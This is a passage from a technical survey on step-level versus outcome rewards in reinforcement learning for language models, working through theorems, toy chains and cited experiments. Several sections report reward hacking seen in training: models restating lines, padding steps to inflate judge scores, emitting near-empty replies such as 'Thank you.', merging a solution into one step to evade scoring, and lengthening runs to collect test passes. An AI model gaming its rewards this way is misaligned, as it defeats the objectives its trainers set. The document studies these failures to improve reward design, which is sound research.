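which is 0.093 at 10 steps and 0.127 at 50. The table adds two other rewards for the same chain. In each case the baseline is the average reward.

| Reward ($p = 0.9$) | Average update, 10 steps | Average update, 50 steps | Ratio, 10 steps | Ratio, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step rewards, $\gamma = 0$ | 0.90 | 4.5 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
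| Step rewards, $\gamma = 1$ | 0.90 | 4.5 | 0.86 | 1.6 |
| Share of steps right, given at the end | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Outcome reward | 0.35 | 0.026 | 1.3 | 0.005 |

At 10 steps, the outcome reward is nearly as informative as the step rewards, and more informative than step rewards that credit each action with all the rewards that follow it. At 50 steps, the outcome reward requires averaging about 190 trajectories for the mean update to be as large as its standard deviation.

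I would give little weight to the near-tie at 10 steps because it is partly due to the baseline. When a policy is usually right, subtracting the average reward raises the variance of step rewards. With raw rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline, the step ratio at 10 steps would be 90 and the outcome ratio 0.54. The result at 50 steps is more reliable because no constant baseline raises the outcome ratio above 0.006.

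### What the example assumes

The step signal grows with the number of steps because all steps share one parameter. If each step had its own parameter, the step ratio would stay at 0.14 per parameter at any length, but the outcome ratio would still fall, from 0.11 at 10 steps to 0.005 at 50. Language models are between these two cases, because all their steps use the same weights but may need different skills.

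The example also assumes that steps succeed or fail independently and that the verifier is exact. If an agent can recover from a failed command by trying another, its chance of success falls more slowly than $p^T$. Verifier errors would weaken or even reverse the step signal.

The strongest assumption is that only complete success earns a reward. Yuan and colleagues called the example illustrative and noted that where partial credit counts toward success, step rewards may be better by only a constant factor. The third row of the table shows this with a reward for the share of correct steps. This reward arrives at the end, like an outcome reward, but its ratio rises slightly with the number of steps and approaches one half.

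$p$ also changes during training. At $p = 0.99$, the policy completes 61% of 50-step chains and the outcome ratio rises back to 1.6, higher than the 0.5 for step rewards with the same kind of baseline. The outcome signal is weakest at the start, when the policy most needs to improve. The revised version of the paper drops the example.

### How much data an outcome reward needs

The chain example compares rewards under only one estimator. A better algorithm might learn more from the same outcomes, and *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* proves that this is possible under some conditions. It studies an offline setting, where the learner has $n$ trajectories from a fixed policy, each labelled only with its total reward, and uses them to search for a better policy.

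The method fits a reward for each state and action so that the fitted rewards along a trajectory add up to the observed total. It does this by least squares on half the data, uses the fitted rewards to label every step in the other half, and passes the result to any algorithm that expects step rewards. For any policy $\pi$, the error in its estimated value is at most of the order

$$T^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

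where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate reward functions, which must contain the true one, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. The coverage coefficient $C$ is the largest ratio between how often $\pi$ takes some action in some state and how often the data do. If a good policy makes a certain move in every run and the data contain it in one run out of twenty, $C$ is at least 20. For an error of $\epsilon$, the learner needs about $T^3 C/\epsilon^2$ trajectories, up to the logarithm, so having only totals costs no more than a polynomial factor in the number of steps.

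Surprisingly, it is enough for the data to cover individual state-action pairs. The obvious proof would require the data to cover whole trajectories, and the coverage coefficient for trajectories can be exponentially larger.

The bound is polynomial in $T$ for a given $C$, but in the chain $C$ itself grows exponentially with $T$, so the bound is consistent with the outcome signal shrinking exponentially there. To write success as a sum of rewards over states and actions, the state has to record whether every step so far was right. A perfect policy always reaches the last step without a mistake and gets it right, whereas the policy with $p = 0.9$ does so with probability $0.9^T$. $C$ is therefore at least $1/0.9^T$, which is about 2.9 for 10 steps, 194 for 50 and 38,000 for 100.

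The theorem also differs from step-by-step verification in what counts as a step reward, and I think this difference matters more in practice. In the theorem, the step rewards always add up to the outcome reward, so it only compares learning from the total with learning from the split. In the chain, splitting a pass-or-fail result would give zero at every step except possibly the last, which adds no information to the total. A verifier that checks each step supplies information that the outcome does not contain, and the theorem does not cover whether that information is useful.

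If the outcome were instead the number of correct steps, the state would only need to record the position in the chain. $C$ would then be 1.1 at any length, and a learner that fits rewards to totals would do nearly as well with totals as with step rewards. Policy-gradient training doesn't fit rewards this way, so the theorem doesn't guarantee this result for it. The paper suggests that any gap seen in experiments probably comes from the algorithms.

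### Learning online

A learner that collects its own data has to find good trajectories as well as learn from them. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives one reassuring and one alarming result for this case.

Coverability is a coefficient that is small when a single distribution of states and actions would cover every policy under consideration. If coverability is bounded and the learner's function classes are rich enough, an algorithm can find a near-optimal policy from outcome rewards in a number of episodes polynomial in the horizon. This number is within a factor of about $T$ of the guarantee for a comparable algorithm that uses step rewards.

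The offline recipe of fitting the rewards first does not carry over to online learning. Chen and colleagues show that a learner that fits a reward model and then uses it to explore can get stuck collecting trajectories that never expose the model's mistakes, and in the worst case it needs infinitely many episodes. Their algorithm chooses the reward model and the value function together and favours combinations with a high predicted value, so it keeps testing optimistic possibilities.

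Step rewards can greatly reduce the number of episodes needed even when a problem has only two steps. In one family of two-step problems with known transitions, each reward depends on $d$ features through a generalised linear function (a weighted sum passed through a fixed curve). With step rewards, existing algorithms find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best in about $d^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes. With only the total reward, any algorithm that gets within 0.1 of the best with probability at least three quarters needs a number of episodes exponential in $d$.

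The proof shows that the outcome-only version is as hard as a known search problem in which the reward is flat almost everywhere. An action is a direction in $d$ dimensions, and it gets no reward unless it is close to a hidden direction. The fraction of directions that are close enough shrinks exponentially with $d$, so nearly every trial gives the same uninformative result. With step rewards, a learner can use the reward function's simple form instead of searching.

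The exponential growth here is in the number of features, with the horizon fixed at two, so this difficulty differs from the one in the chain. It also doesn't contradict the reassuring result, because that result depends on coverage, while the advantage of step rewards here comes from the structure of the reward function. Coverage can be poor even in a two-step problem if the set of possible actions is large enough.

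### How far back an outcome can reach

*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) comes closest to a general version of the chain. Emadi treats both production lines and chains of reasoning as a series of stages in which only the final result is tested, and asks how many trajectories a learner needs to tell whether a particular step was good or bad.

Suppose the step leaves the process in one of two distributions of states, depending on whether it was good. The later steps blur them together. The contraction coefficient $\eta$, between 0 and 1, is the largest fraction of the difference that can survive one more step. With $\Delta^2$ for the initial difference and $k$ for the number of steps remaining, at most $\eta^k\Delta^2$ is left in the outcome. Reliable detection therefore takes at least about $1/(\eta^k\Delta^2)$ trajectories. Solving for $k$ gives the critical horizon for a budget of $n$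 trajectories:

$$k \lesssim \frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

With a million trajectories, $\Delta^2 = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.9$, outcomes can carry usable information about steps up to roughly 109 from the end. At $\eta = 0.7$, the limit is 32. Doubling the number of trajectories at $\eta = 0.9$ adds only six to seven steps to the limit.

The chain fits this description. An unspoiled state is followed by a spoiled one with probability 0.1, and a spoiled state is always followed by another spoiled one. These two next-state distributions overlap by 0.1, so one of Emadi's bounds implies that $\eta$ is at most 0.9. The chance of success is also multiplied by 0.9 at each step. Emadi attributes the difference from the polynomial result to coverage, which worsens exponentially with the horizon in this setting.

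If the outcomes of any two continuations sampled from the same point have correlation $\rho$, any number of them gives at most as much information as $1/\rho$ independent ones, which is ten at a correlation of 0.1. Intermediate checks help more because the learning signal's decay starts over at each one. If every step weakens the signal equally, spacing the checks evenly gives the strongest signal at the step where it is weakest. But to keep the data requirement polynomial, the number of checks must grow almost in proportion to the process length $T$, at least as fast as $T/\log T$.

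This kind of limit applies to the current policy and can ease as the policy improves. If good and bad first steps lead to almost the same outcomes under the current policy, the first step hardly matters for that policy. In the 50-step chain, getting the first step right raises the chance of success from zero to only 0.6%, because the policy will probably fail at a later step. As the later steps improve, the first step matters more and its effect becomes easier to detect. Learning can in principle work backwards from the end, provided that some attempts succeed.

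### Groups in which every attempt fails

In the 50-step chain, one attempt in 194 succeeds, so about 96% of groups of eight contain no success and give GRPO no learning signal. In a group with one success, the normalisation amplifies that rare success by giving the response an advantage of 2.6.

One remedy for groups without a success is a graded outcome reward. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model to carry out long tasks in a Linux terminal, some taking more than 300 tool calls. Many of the training tasks were too hard for the model to complete, but each task's verifier tests separate assertions, such as that a file exists or that a program gives the right output. The reward is the number of assertions that pass, divided by 20.

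Yang and colleagues divide the number of assertions passed by 20 for every task, so passing 10 out of 20 earns 0.5 and passing 2 out of 4 earns 0.1. They designed harder tasks with more assertions and wanted to reward the extra work. They call this a dense process reward, but the whole reward is given at the last token. A value function has to spread the credit over the turns, and because the model attempts each task only once per update, there are no other attempts at the same task to compare with.

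After training with the graded reward, the model resolved 64.0% of the 89 terminal tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, up from 49.4%. An earlier run with a pass-or-fail reward improved only from 43.8% to 47.2%. A third run, with the graded reward but without the final filtering of tasks, reached 59.9%. No run changed only the reward, so the whole difference between the graded and pass-or-fail runs should not be credited to it. The pass-or-fail run also used different training tasks, began from a weaker model and had an untrained value function.

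The graded reward also changes the objective. On a task with four assertions, the first and fourth each add 0.05, although only the fourth turns a failure into a success. An earlier variant distinguished success from partial progress by giving 1 for a solved task and at most 0.4 for an unsolved one. The plain count also creates an incentive to continue just to collect more passes. In experiments with a smaller model, Yang and colleagues saw the number of turns grow out of control. In the main run, it roughly doubled, from 10 to 21, and then levelled off.

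### When step credit depends on success

Step credit estimated from sampled continuations has no such source of partial credit. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested what happens to it when a model never succeeds. The model gets a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph, a starting node at the centre and a target at the tip of one branch, and must write out the path between them. In the hard version, the graph has ten branches of ten nodes each, and their 1.5-billion-parameter model never produced a correct path.

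Prakash and Buvanesh compared four methods: a variant of GRPO with outcome rewards; VinePPO, which takes its step credit from sampled continuations; a method that samples the continuations from a different model, called the prover; and one that rewards at least one success among several attempts. All four stayed at zero success. Giving the two methods with step credit about five times as much training time made no difference. On an easy version with three branches of three nodes, where the model began with about 20% success, all four learned the task, and VinePPO needed fewer updates than the GRPO variant.

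VinePPO's failure follows from its formula. If no continuation succeeds from either before or after a step, the step's credit is zero minus zero. Emadi says VinePPO brings the effective depth of a task below the critical horizon, but its continuations still have to run to the end, and in this case none reached it.

Prakash and Buvanesh tried two stronger provers, which solved about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. Because these provers' continuations sometimes succeeded, about half of the steps or slightly more received non-zero credit. The trained model still never solved a hard graph, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters. They suspect, but did not test, that the provers behaved too differently from the model, so that a step the prover could build on was no use to the model.

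None of these methods used a verifier that checks a step without completing the task. Such a verifier can provide a learning signal even when success is extremely unlikely. In a 50-step chain with $p = 0.5$, the chance of success is below one in a quadrillion, while the average update from step rewards is 12.5.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) came closer to this situation with a single competition problem that asks how many integer pairs satisfy an equation. A language model judge gave partial credit for five intermediate results, with larger rewards for later ones. The researchers trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model: the original, one already trained towards the correct answer, and one already trained away from it.

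| Starting model | Before training | Outcome reward | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained towards the answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Original | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Trained away from the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Partial credit greatly increased the success rate of the original model, which already succeeded occasionally (in five of 128 samples), but it did not change the success rate of the suppressed model. The suppressed model's average reward still rose to about 0.6, so it was reaching intermediate results without getting to the answer. Rewards for the early steps can teach a policy to reach the last milestone, but the policy still has to produce the final step by chance before any reward can reinforce it.

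The experiment is a favourable case for partial credit, because Clay and colleagues built the judge around the known solution to one problem. They also tested a simpler task, in which a model had to produce a particular film quotation. Rewarding similarity to the quotation raised one small model's exact matches from 0.5% to nearly 50%, compared with 10% under the outcome reward. But when the model had already been trained to produce the quotation more often, the graded reward did worse than the outcome reward, probably because near misses received almost as much reward as the exact text.

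Prakash and Buvanesh got a model to solve the hard star graphs using the outcome reward alone, by mixing them with an equal number of easier graphs that had five branches of five nodes. Two other kinds of easier graph didn't help, and success on the hard graphs stayed at zero. With two branches of five nodes, the model learned to explore only two branches before answering, and with five branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer in the list of connections. Mixing all three easier kinds with the hard graphs did work, so a trainer may not need to know in advance which kind will transfer. The easier tasks still have to be ones that the model sometimes solves.

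## What step rewards optimise when the verifier is exact

A verifier that checks each step can produce a large update on a task the policy almost never completes, but the update may not make completion more likely. Although an exact verifier adds no bias from errors, its criterion still differs from final success, and the difference can be large enough that the update makes completion less likely.

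### Imitating the policy's own approved actions

Yuan and colleagues interpret the step-reward gradient as a kind of imitation. Let $\mathcal V(s,a)$ be 1 if the verifier approves action $a$ in state $s$ and 0 if it does not. Collect states with the current policy, then hold their distribution fixed. In state $s$, the policy picks an approved action with probability

$$P_\theta(s) = \sum_{\text{approved }a} \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

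The objective $J_{\mathcal V}$ is the average of this probability over the collected states. With those states fixed, the identity $\nabla\pi = \pi\nabla\log\pi$ gives its gradient as the average of

$$\nabla P_\theta(s) = \sum_{\text{approved }a} \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Now consider a trainer who samples actions from the current policy, throws away the ones the verifier rejects, and trains the model to make the rest more likely. This trainer's objective $L$ is the average, over the same states, of

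$$\sum_{\text{approved }a} \pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\,\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

The gradient of $L$ has the same form as that of $J_{\mathcal V}$, except that the weights come from the old policy. Before the first update the old and current policies are the same, so the two gradients are equal.

The policy therefore learns to imitate those of its own actions that the verifier approves. Suppose a state has two right actions, which the policy picks with probabilities 0.6 and 0.1, and one wrong action, with probability 0.3. If each action has its own logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability), the gradient on a logit is the action's probability times $\mathcal V - 0.7$, where $\mathcal V$ is 1 for a right action and 0 for a wrong one, and 0.7 is the total probability of the right actions. The gradients are +0.18, +0.03 and −0.21. The common right action gains six times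 as much as the rare one, even if the rare one is the better move, and a right action that the policy never samples gains nothing.

The equality holds only at the starting point. If the trainer kept optimising $L$ on the same samples, the policy would settle on choosing the two right actions with probabilities of 86% and 14%, although any mixture of the two maximises $J_{\mathcal V}$. Yuan and colleagues therefore call the connection local and do not equate their method with behavioural cloning, which trains a model to copy a demonstrator.

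Fixing the states also removes the effect of an action on what comes next. If the states change with the policy, the gradient of the expected number of approvals is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t) \sum_{k\ge t} \mathcal V(s_k,a_k)\right]$$

and the fixed-state version keeps only the terms with $k=t$. Suppose the verifier approves two opening moves, each with probability 0.5, but the policy's next move is right 90% of the time after one opening and 30% after the other. The fixed-state gradient does not favour either opening. The full gradient adds 0.25 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.15 to the log-odds of the first. Dropping this term does no harm if the verifier has already looked ahead and rejects the second opening.

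In the actual training, the method also affects which states the policy visits. It samples four candidate actions in each state and carries out one with the highest score. If half of the policy's candidates are right, about 94% of the executed moves are right, and 52% of ten-move runs contain no mistake, compared with 0.1% if the policy acted on its own. Training therefore covers positions reached after many good moves, which the policy would seldom reach by itself, but few of the positions that follow its own mistakes. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of this shift may vary between tasks, and do not claim the invariance that potential-based shaping provides.

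### Correct steps that make no progress

The verifier's criterion can be a bigger problem than the choice of states. Suppose a proof needs three useful steps and the policy has at most four turns. At each turn the policy either attempts the next useful step, which is right with probability 0.8, or restates the previous line, which is always valid. A wrong step ends the run. The policy currently attempts a useful step half the time, so its chance of finishing the proof is 0.16. The table shows what happens to the first step under two exact measures.

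| First step | Is it correct? | Chance of finishing afterwards | Change in that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement | 1 | 0.064 | −0.096 |
| Useful step, right | 1 | 0.32 | +0.16 |
| Useful step, wrong | 0 | 0 | −0.16 |

An attempt earns an average correctness reward of 0.8, and a restatement earns 1. With a discount of zero, the gradient of the step reward with respect to the log-odds of attempting is 0.25 × (0.8 − 1) = −0.05. The gradient of final success with respect to the same log-odds is 0.25 × (0.256 − 0.064) = +0.048. Training on the step rewards therefore makes the policy attempt less often, even though the verifier makes no mistakes and attempting raises the chance of final success.

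Counting later rewards makes this worse. A policy that makes four restatements earns a total of 4 and never finishes the proof, while one that always attempts the next step earns about 1.95 and finishes 51% of the time. With more data, the policy would only learn sooner to restate instead of attempting the next step.

The simplest fix is to change the criterion so that restatements earn 0. The step gradient would then be +0.20, in the same direction as success. The Sokoban rewards already work this way, but they rely on a solver that can search for the shortest solution. For a proof in ordinary language, checking whether a line helps is usually harder than checking whether it follows.

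### Progress measured by another policy

Setlur and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, proposed measuring whether a step helps by the change in the probability of success. The policy that completes the solution for this measurement is a separate one, the prover $\mu$. The progress reward is the prover's advantage:

$$A^\mu(s,a) = Q^\mu(s,a) - V^\mu(s)$$

Here $V^\mu(s)$ is the prover's chance of success from state $s$, and $Q^\mu(s,a)$ is its chance after the policy takes step $a$ from that state. The update weights each step by $Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha A^\mu(s,a)$, so the final outcome still counts through $Q^\pi$, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of progress, $A^\mu$.

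Using the policy as its own prover would have the same average effect as raising the learning rate. $A^\pi$ differs from $Q^\pi$ only by a baseline, so the expected gradient would be $(1+\alpha)\nabla J$, a multiple of the outcome gradient. A separate prover can better distinguish steps after which the policy has similar success rates. Suppose the policy succeeds 4% of the time after step X and 1% after step Y. A prover that makes eight attempts with the policy and succeeds if any of them does would succeed 28% of the time after X and 8% after Y, widening the gap from 3 percentage points to 20.

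A very strong prover would remove the gap again, because it could finish after either step, and a hopeless one would finish after neither. Setlur and colleagues turned this into a condition on the prover. Their lower bound on the policy's improvement grows with

$$\operatorname{Var}_{a\sim\pi}\left[A^\mu(s,a)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[A^\mu(s,a)\,A^\pi(s,a)\right]$$

averaged over states. The variance is high when the prover's results separate the steps that the policy actually takes. The second term falls below zero when the prover does well after steps that lead the policy to fail. Several attempts by the policy itself usually satisfy both requirements, so a good prover need not be a better model.

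They trained a model to predict these advantages and used its predictions as rewards. They reported that reinforcement learning with these rewards needed five to six times fewer samples and gained more than 6% in accuracy, compared with using reward models that judge only whole responses. This was one of the first clear successes for step rewards in training language models. Prakash and Buvanesh later found a counterexample in their star-graph experiments, where provers that solved most of the hard graphs did not help a model that solved none.

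The effect of progress rewards also depends on how the trainer adds them up. If it sums them over a whole trajectory, the prover's intermediate values cancel, as in potential-based shaping, leaving only the outcome minus a constant. If it instead credits each step with only its immediate progress, those values don't cancel, so the policy can earn credit for setting up solutions that only the prover can complete.

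### Adding up step scores

Scores from judges that rate each step's correctness do not cancel in this way. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) blame much of these judges' poor record in training on adding up the step scores. Their example is a response that gives the wrong answer to a question about rotating a complex number. The first three steps restate the question and plan, and the other six carry out the solution. Their judge correctly gave the wrong steps negative scores. The last column shows the exact form of the alternative they propose.

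| Step | Score | Sum of scores from here on | Minimum return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

Without a baseline, the summed return makes planning more likely and every step of the solution less likely, including step 4, which the judge scored at 0.90. Over many updates, the model learns to plan without ever solving the problem. The range of the sum also grows with the number of steps, so a model can raise its return by adding steps of a kind that scores well.

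The alternative takes the worst step as the value of the whole response. If step $w$ has the lowest score, the return is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & t\le w\\ 0 & t>w\end{cases}$$

Steps before the worst one share its score because they led to it, and steps after it have no further effect on the minimum. In practice, Cheng and colleagues use a smooth version that multiplies each score by a weight and then adds up the results as usual:

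$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\,r_i$$

As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, only the worst score contributes. At $T=1$, all nine steps in the rotation example have negative returns. The lowest is −0.32 at step 5, where the first mistake occurs. Training used $T=0.1$.

On a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, training with summed scores collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model's average over five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to around 30. Training with the minimum form stayed stable for more than 200 steps. Using only the judge's scores, its best checkpoint averaged 49.3, compared with 48.3 for outcome rewards alone. It also matched the accuracy of outcome rewards on one benchmark in about 30% of the training steps.

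Adding outcome rewards for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3. Most of the combination's lead over the judge alone and outcomes alone comes from one small competition set, on which it scored 82.5% and they each scored 60.0%. On the other four benchmarks, the combination averaged 46.0, the judge alone 45.4 and outcomes alone 45.3. The combination also had the highest average with two other base models, by two to three points, which is better evidence for it.

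The minimum form did not solve the problem of idle steps. In the proof example, four restatements have a minimum of 1, while a policy that always attempts the next step has an average minimum of 0.51. Extra steps can no longer raise the return, but each one can lower it, so the safest response is nearly empty. Every run that relied only on the judge eventually produced such responses. In the main run, at step 270, the judge's scores rose sharply as correct answers fell, and the model began to write "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday." or nothing. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the judge's design, because it scores each step without accounting for the missing solution. The same problem would occur with a perfect judge of correctness, since an empty response contains no errors.

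The baseline can also create an incentive to use fewer steps. One variant subtracted the average step score of the other responses at every step. When that average is 0.1, a ten-step response loses 1.0 from the return of its first step, while a two-step response loses 0.2. The model learned to put its entire solution into one very long step, which left the judge with no separate steps to score.

### Rewards for partly passed test suites

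Tests of a computer program can be exact and still add up badly. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, study tasks in which a model writes a complete program, sees the test results and may try again, up to four times. Each attempt gets a graded reward for the tests it passes:

$$r = \sum_j w_j\,p_j$$

where $p_j$ is 1 if the program passes test $j$ and $w_j$ is the weight of that test. With equal weights, this is the share of tests passed.

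Most tests are easy for the model. On 53% of the problems in one training set, more than 90% of the tests had a pass rate above 0.8 before training began. The group's average reward is $\sum_j w_j\rho_j$, where $w_j$ is the weight of test $j$ and $\rho_j$ is its pass rate, so easy tests contribute most of it because there are so many of them. Wang and colleagues call this cardinality bias. A program beats the average mainly by passing more easy tests, even if another program passes some of the tests that most of the group fails.

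In the paper's example, a suite has 100 easy tests with a pass rate of 0.95 each and 10 hard tests with a pass rate of 0.20 each. Program A passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, while Program B passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones.

| Weighting | Weight of an easy test | Weight of a hard test | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tests passed | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
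| By difficulty | 0.150 | 0.670 | 13.5 | 10.85 |
| By difficulty and density | 0.0015 | 0.067 | 0.135 | 0.41 |

Weighting by difficulty makes a hard test worth more than four easy ones, but A still wins because there are ten times as many easy tests. The correction, called VeRPO, also divides by the number of tests with a similar pass rate:

$$w_j = \frac{e^{-\alpha\rho_j}}{\hat N(\rho_j)+\delta}, \qquad \hat N(\rho_j) = \sum_{k} e^{-(\rho_j-\rho_k)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

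$\hat N$ is a smoothed count of the tests with pass rates near $\rho_j$, $\sigma$ sets how quickly a test's contribution falls as its pass rate moves away from $\rho_j$, and $\delta$ prevents division by zero. The hundred easy tests together now have roughly the weight of one test, and B ranks above A.

The bias comes from the objective, because many of the terms in its gradient, $\sum_j w_j\nabla\rho_j$, belong to easy tests. Wang and colleagues attribute the bias to the baseline, but subtracting a baseline does not change the average update. If each test had its own log-odds of passing, its term would be proportional to $w_j\rho_j(1-\rho_j)$. Easy tests would then make up 75% of the total with equal weights, 40% with weights for difficulty and 6% with VeRPO. VeRPO's correction therefore still works under this explanation, but it treats a shared pass rate as a sign of redundancy, and two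 unrelated tests can have the same pass rate by coincidence.

VeRPO adds the graded advantage to an outcome advantage, which is based on whether the final program passes every test. The table shows an 8-billion-parameter model's success rates on competitive programming problems when trained with each graded reward alone and then with the outcome advantage added.

| Graded reward | Alone | With the outcome term |
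|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary GRPO) | – | 31.6% |
| Share of tests passed | 29.4% | 35.8% |
| Weighted by difficulty | 35.2% | 35.1% |
| VeRPO weights | 37.6% | 40.4% |

Rewarding the share of tests passed left far fewer groups without an update than the pass-or-fail reward did, but training on that share alone produced a worse model. Weighting by difficulty scored higher than GRPO on these problems but lower on three of the four other benchmarks. The full method scored 8.8 points higher than GRPO, but it also changes the normalisation and the outcome term, which favours solutions found in fewer attempts. With those changes but without the graded reward, the model scored 34.7%, so partial credit accounts for about 5.8 of the 8.8 points.

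### Keeping the outcome in charge

VeRPO uses its outcome term in every group. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) goes further and uses step scores only when every answer in a group is wrong. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, the outcomes already distinguish the responses, so the update is exactly that of GRPO. If every answer is wrong, a process reward model scores the steps. The algorithm then credits each step with the sum of the scores from that step onward and normalises these sums across the group.

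Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model got every sampled answer wrong on 45.6% of the prompts from a standard competition set and 82.9% of the prompts from a harder one, so the gate opens often. Step credit fades on a prompt as the model begins to solve it, but the judge remains the only source of reward on prompts the model never solves.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that the advantages do not change if a change in style multiplies all the summed step scores for a prompt by the same positive number, or adds the same amount to all of them. This guarantee applies to the sums, not to the individual scores. If a stylistic trick adds 0.1 to the score of every step, the sum starting at the first step rises by 1.0 in a ten-step response and by 0.2 in a two-step response. The incentive to add steps that Cheng and colleagues found in summed returns can therefore remain inside the gate.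 Agrawal and colleagues also warn that systematic errors in the judge can still affect these updates.

The reported gains over GRPO average about 20% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. These are averages of relative gains, and in percentage points the averages are about 3.0 and 1.6. Deciding when to use the judge mattered more than how finely it assigned credit. Across six benchmarks, the smaller model averaged 24.8% with GRPO, 27.8% with the full method, and 21.7% without the gate, when the step scores applied to every group. A cruder reward, which multiplies all the step scores into one number for the response, averaged 26.7% with the gate and about 10% without it.

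On prompts chosen for their difficulty, even the full method hardly raised the number of correct answers. A second judge that was not used in training gave the responses higher scores, but only 1.6% were correct.

*VICT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit to each step using the outcome verifier's own checks, so it needs no separate judge. A verifier often checks several facts before it returns one number. In an online shopping task, for example, it might check the product's category, colour and price. *VICT* records these facts separately and links each one to the actions that demonstrably changed it, revealed it, violated it or made it final. It then looks for a small set of facts that explains the score, meaning facts whose removal would lower a successful score or whose repair would raise a failing one.

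Only actions linked to those facts receive a correction, which is limited in size:

$$A_t = A^{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\operatorname{clip}(A_t^{\text{VICT}}, -c, c)$$

$A^{\text{base}}$ is the ordinary group advantage. If $\lambda c$ were 0.3, the actions in a failed run with a base advantage of −0.58 could have advantages between −0.88 and −0.28. A useful search would still lose probability, though less than buying the wrong item would. The correction can turn a penalty into a reward only if $\lambda c$ is larger in magnitude than the base advantage.

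If the evidence is incomplete or ambiguous, the method abstains and leaves the base advantage unchanged. In checks before training, the abstention rate was 8.1% on household tasks in a text-based simulator and 11.6% on shopping tasks. The method also abstains when the base advantage is about zero, so it adds nothing for a group in which every attempt gets the same score. VeriGate does supply step credit in those groups when the shared score is zero, so the two methods address different failures.

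Li and colleagues prove that every non-zero correction has a recorded link from an action to a relevant fact, through a version of the verifier that reproduces the original score within a set tolerance. They say that the link does not show the action was necessary or the best available, and that their method, unlike reward shaping, does not preserve the optimal policy. They also compare several ways of using the same verifier in experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model.

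| Credit rule | Household tasks | Shopping tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| Links assigned at random | 79.4% | 67.3% |
| Credit only for the final commitment | 86.1% | 75.4% |
| Every verified fact as a reward | 88.6% | 78.2% |
| Full method | 93.7% | 83.6% |

Rewarding every fact directly produced most of the gain, so rewarding what the verifier already checks helps even with a crude credit rule. The last five points came from giving credit only to linked actions and relevant facts. Random links added almost nothing, so uneven credit alone does not explain the improvement.

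*Group Verification-based Policy Optimization for Interactive Coding Agents* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces GVPO, which shapes the advantage with both the final outcome and feedback during the task, such as a failed code execution. Step credit can therefore enter at any turn in which the agent runs code. The execution signal is exact about whether the code ran, but an agent that only printed a variable at every turn would never trigger an error, so the incentive to finish the task has to come from the outcome term. Shaping the advantage is also less constrained than potential-based shaping and does not inherit its guarantee.

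Conditional reward modeling, which *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) introduced, ties the step scores to the outcome by the rules of probability. Each score estimates the chance that a step keeps the solution on course, given that all the earlier steps did. With $p_t$ for the score of step $t$, the chance that the whole solution is right is

$$P(\text{right}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t$$

Four steps that each score 0.9 have a product of 0.66. If the reward for each step is the log of its score, $\log p_t$, the rewards add up to the log of the chance of success, and a harmless restatement, which scores 1, earns nothing. The policy receives a reward at every step, but the total cannot rise above zero however many steps it adds. This protects against padding only if the scores are right about the outcome as well as the steps, because a response that only restates the problem must end with a product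 near zero. The paper reported that its reward model did better than others in selecting among sampled answers, in guided search and in reinforcement learning.

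## How verifier errors bias a single gradient

A step verifier's errors move the policy gradient computed from its rewards, $\hat g$, away from $g^\star$, the gradient that an exact verifier would give. The size of the shift depends on how often the verifier errs, and often even more on which actions it gets wrong.

### A bound from the error rate

Yuan and colleagues bound the bias $\hat g - g^\star$ with two numbers. The verifier error rate $\bar\epsilon$ is the share of the policy's own state-action pairs on which the verifier in use, $\hat{\mathcal V}$, disagrees with an exact one, $\mathcal V^\star$. The other number, $G$, is an upper limit on the length of the score $\nabla\log\pi$. Both verifiers return 0 or 1, the discount is zero and the distribution of states is fixed, so each gradient is the average of verdict times score. Subtracting one from the other gives

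$$\hat g - g^\star = \mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{\mathcal V} - \mathcal V^\star)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\right]$$

The bracket is 0 where the verifiers agree, +1 for a false positive and −1 for a false negative. The length of an average vector is at most the average of the lengths, so

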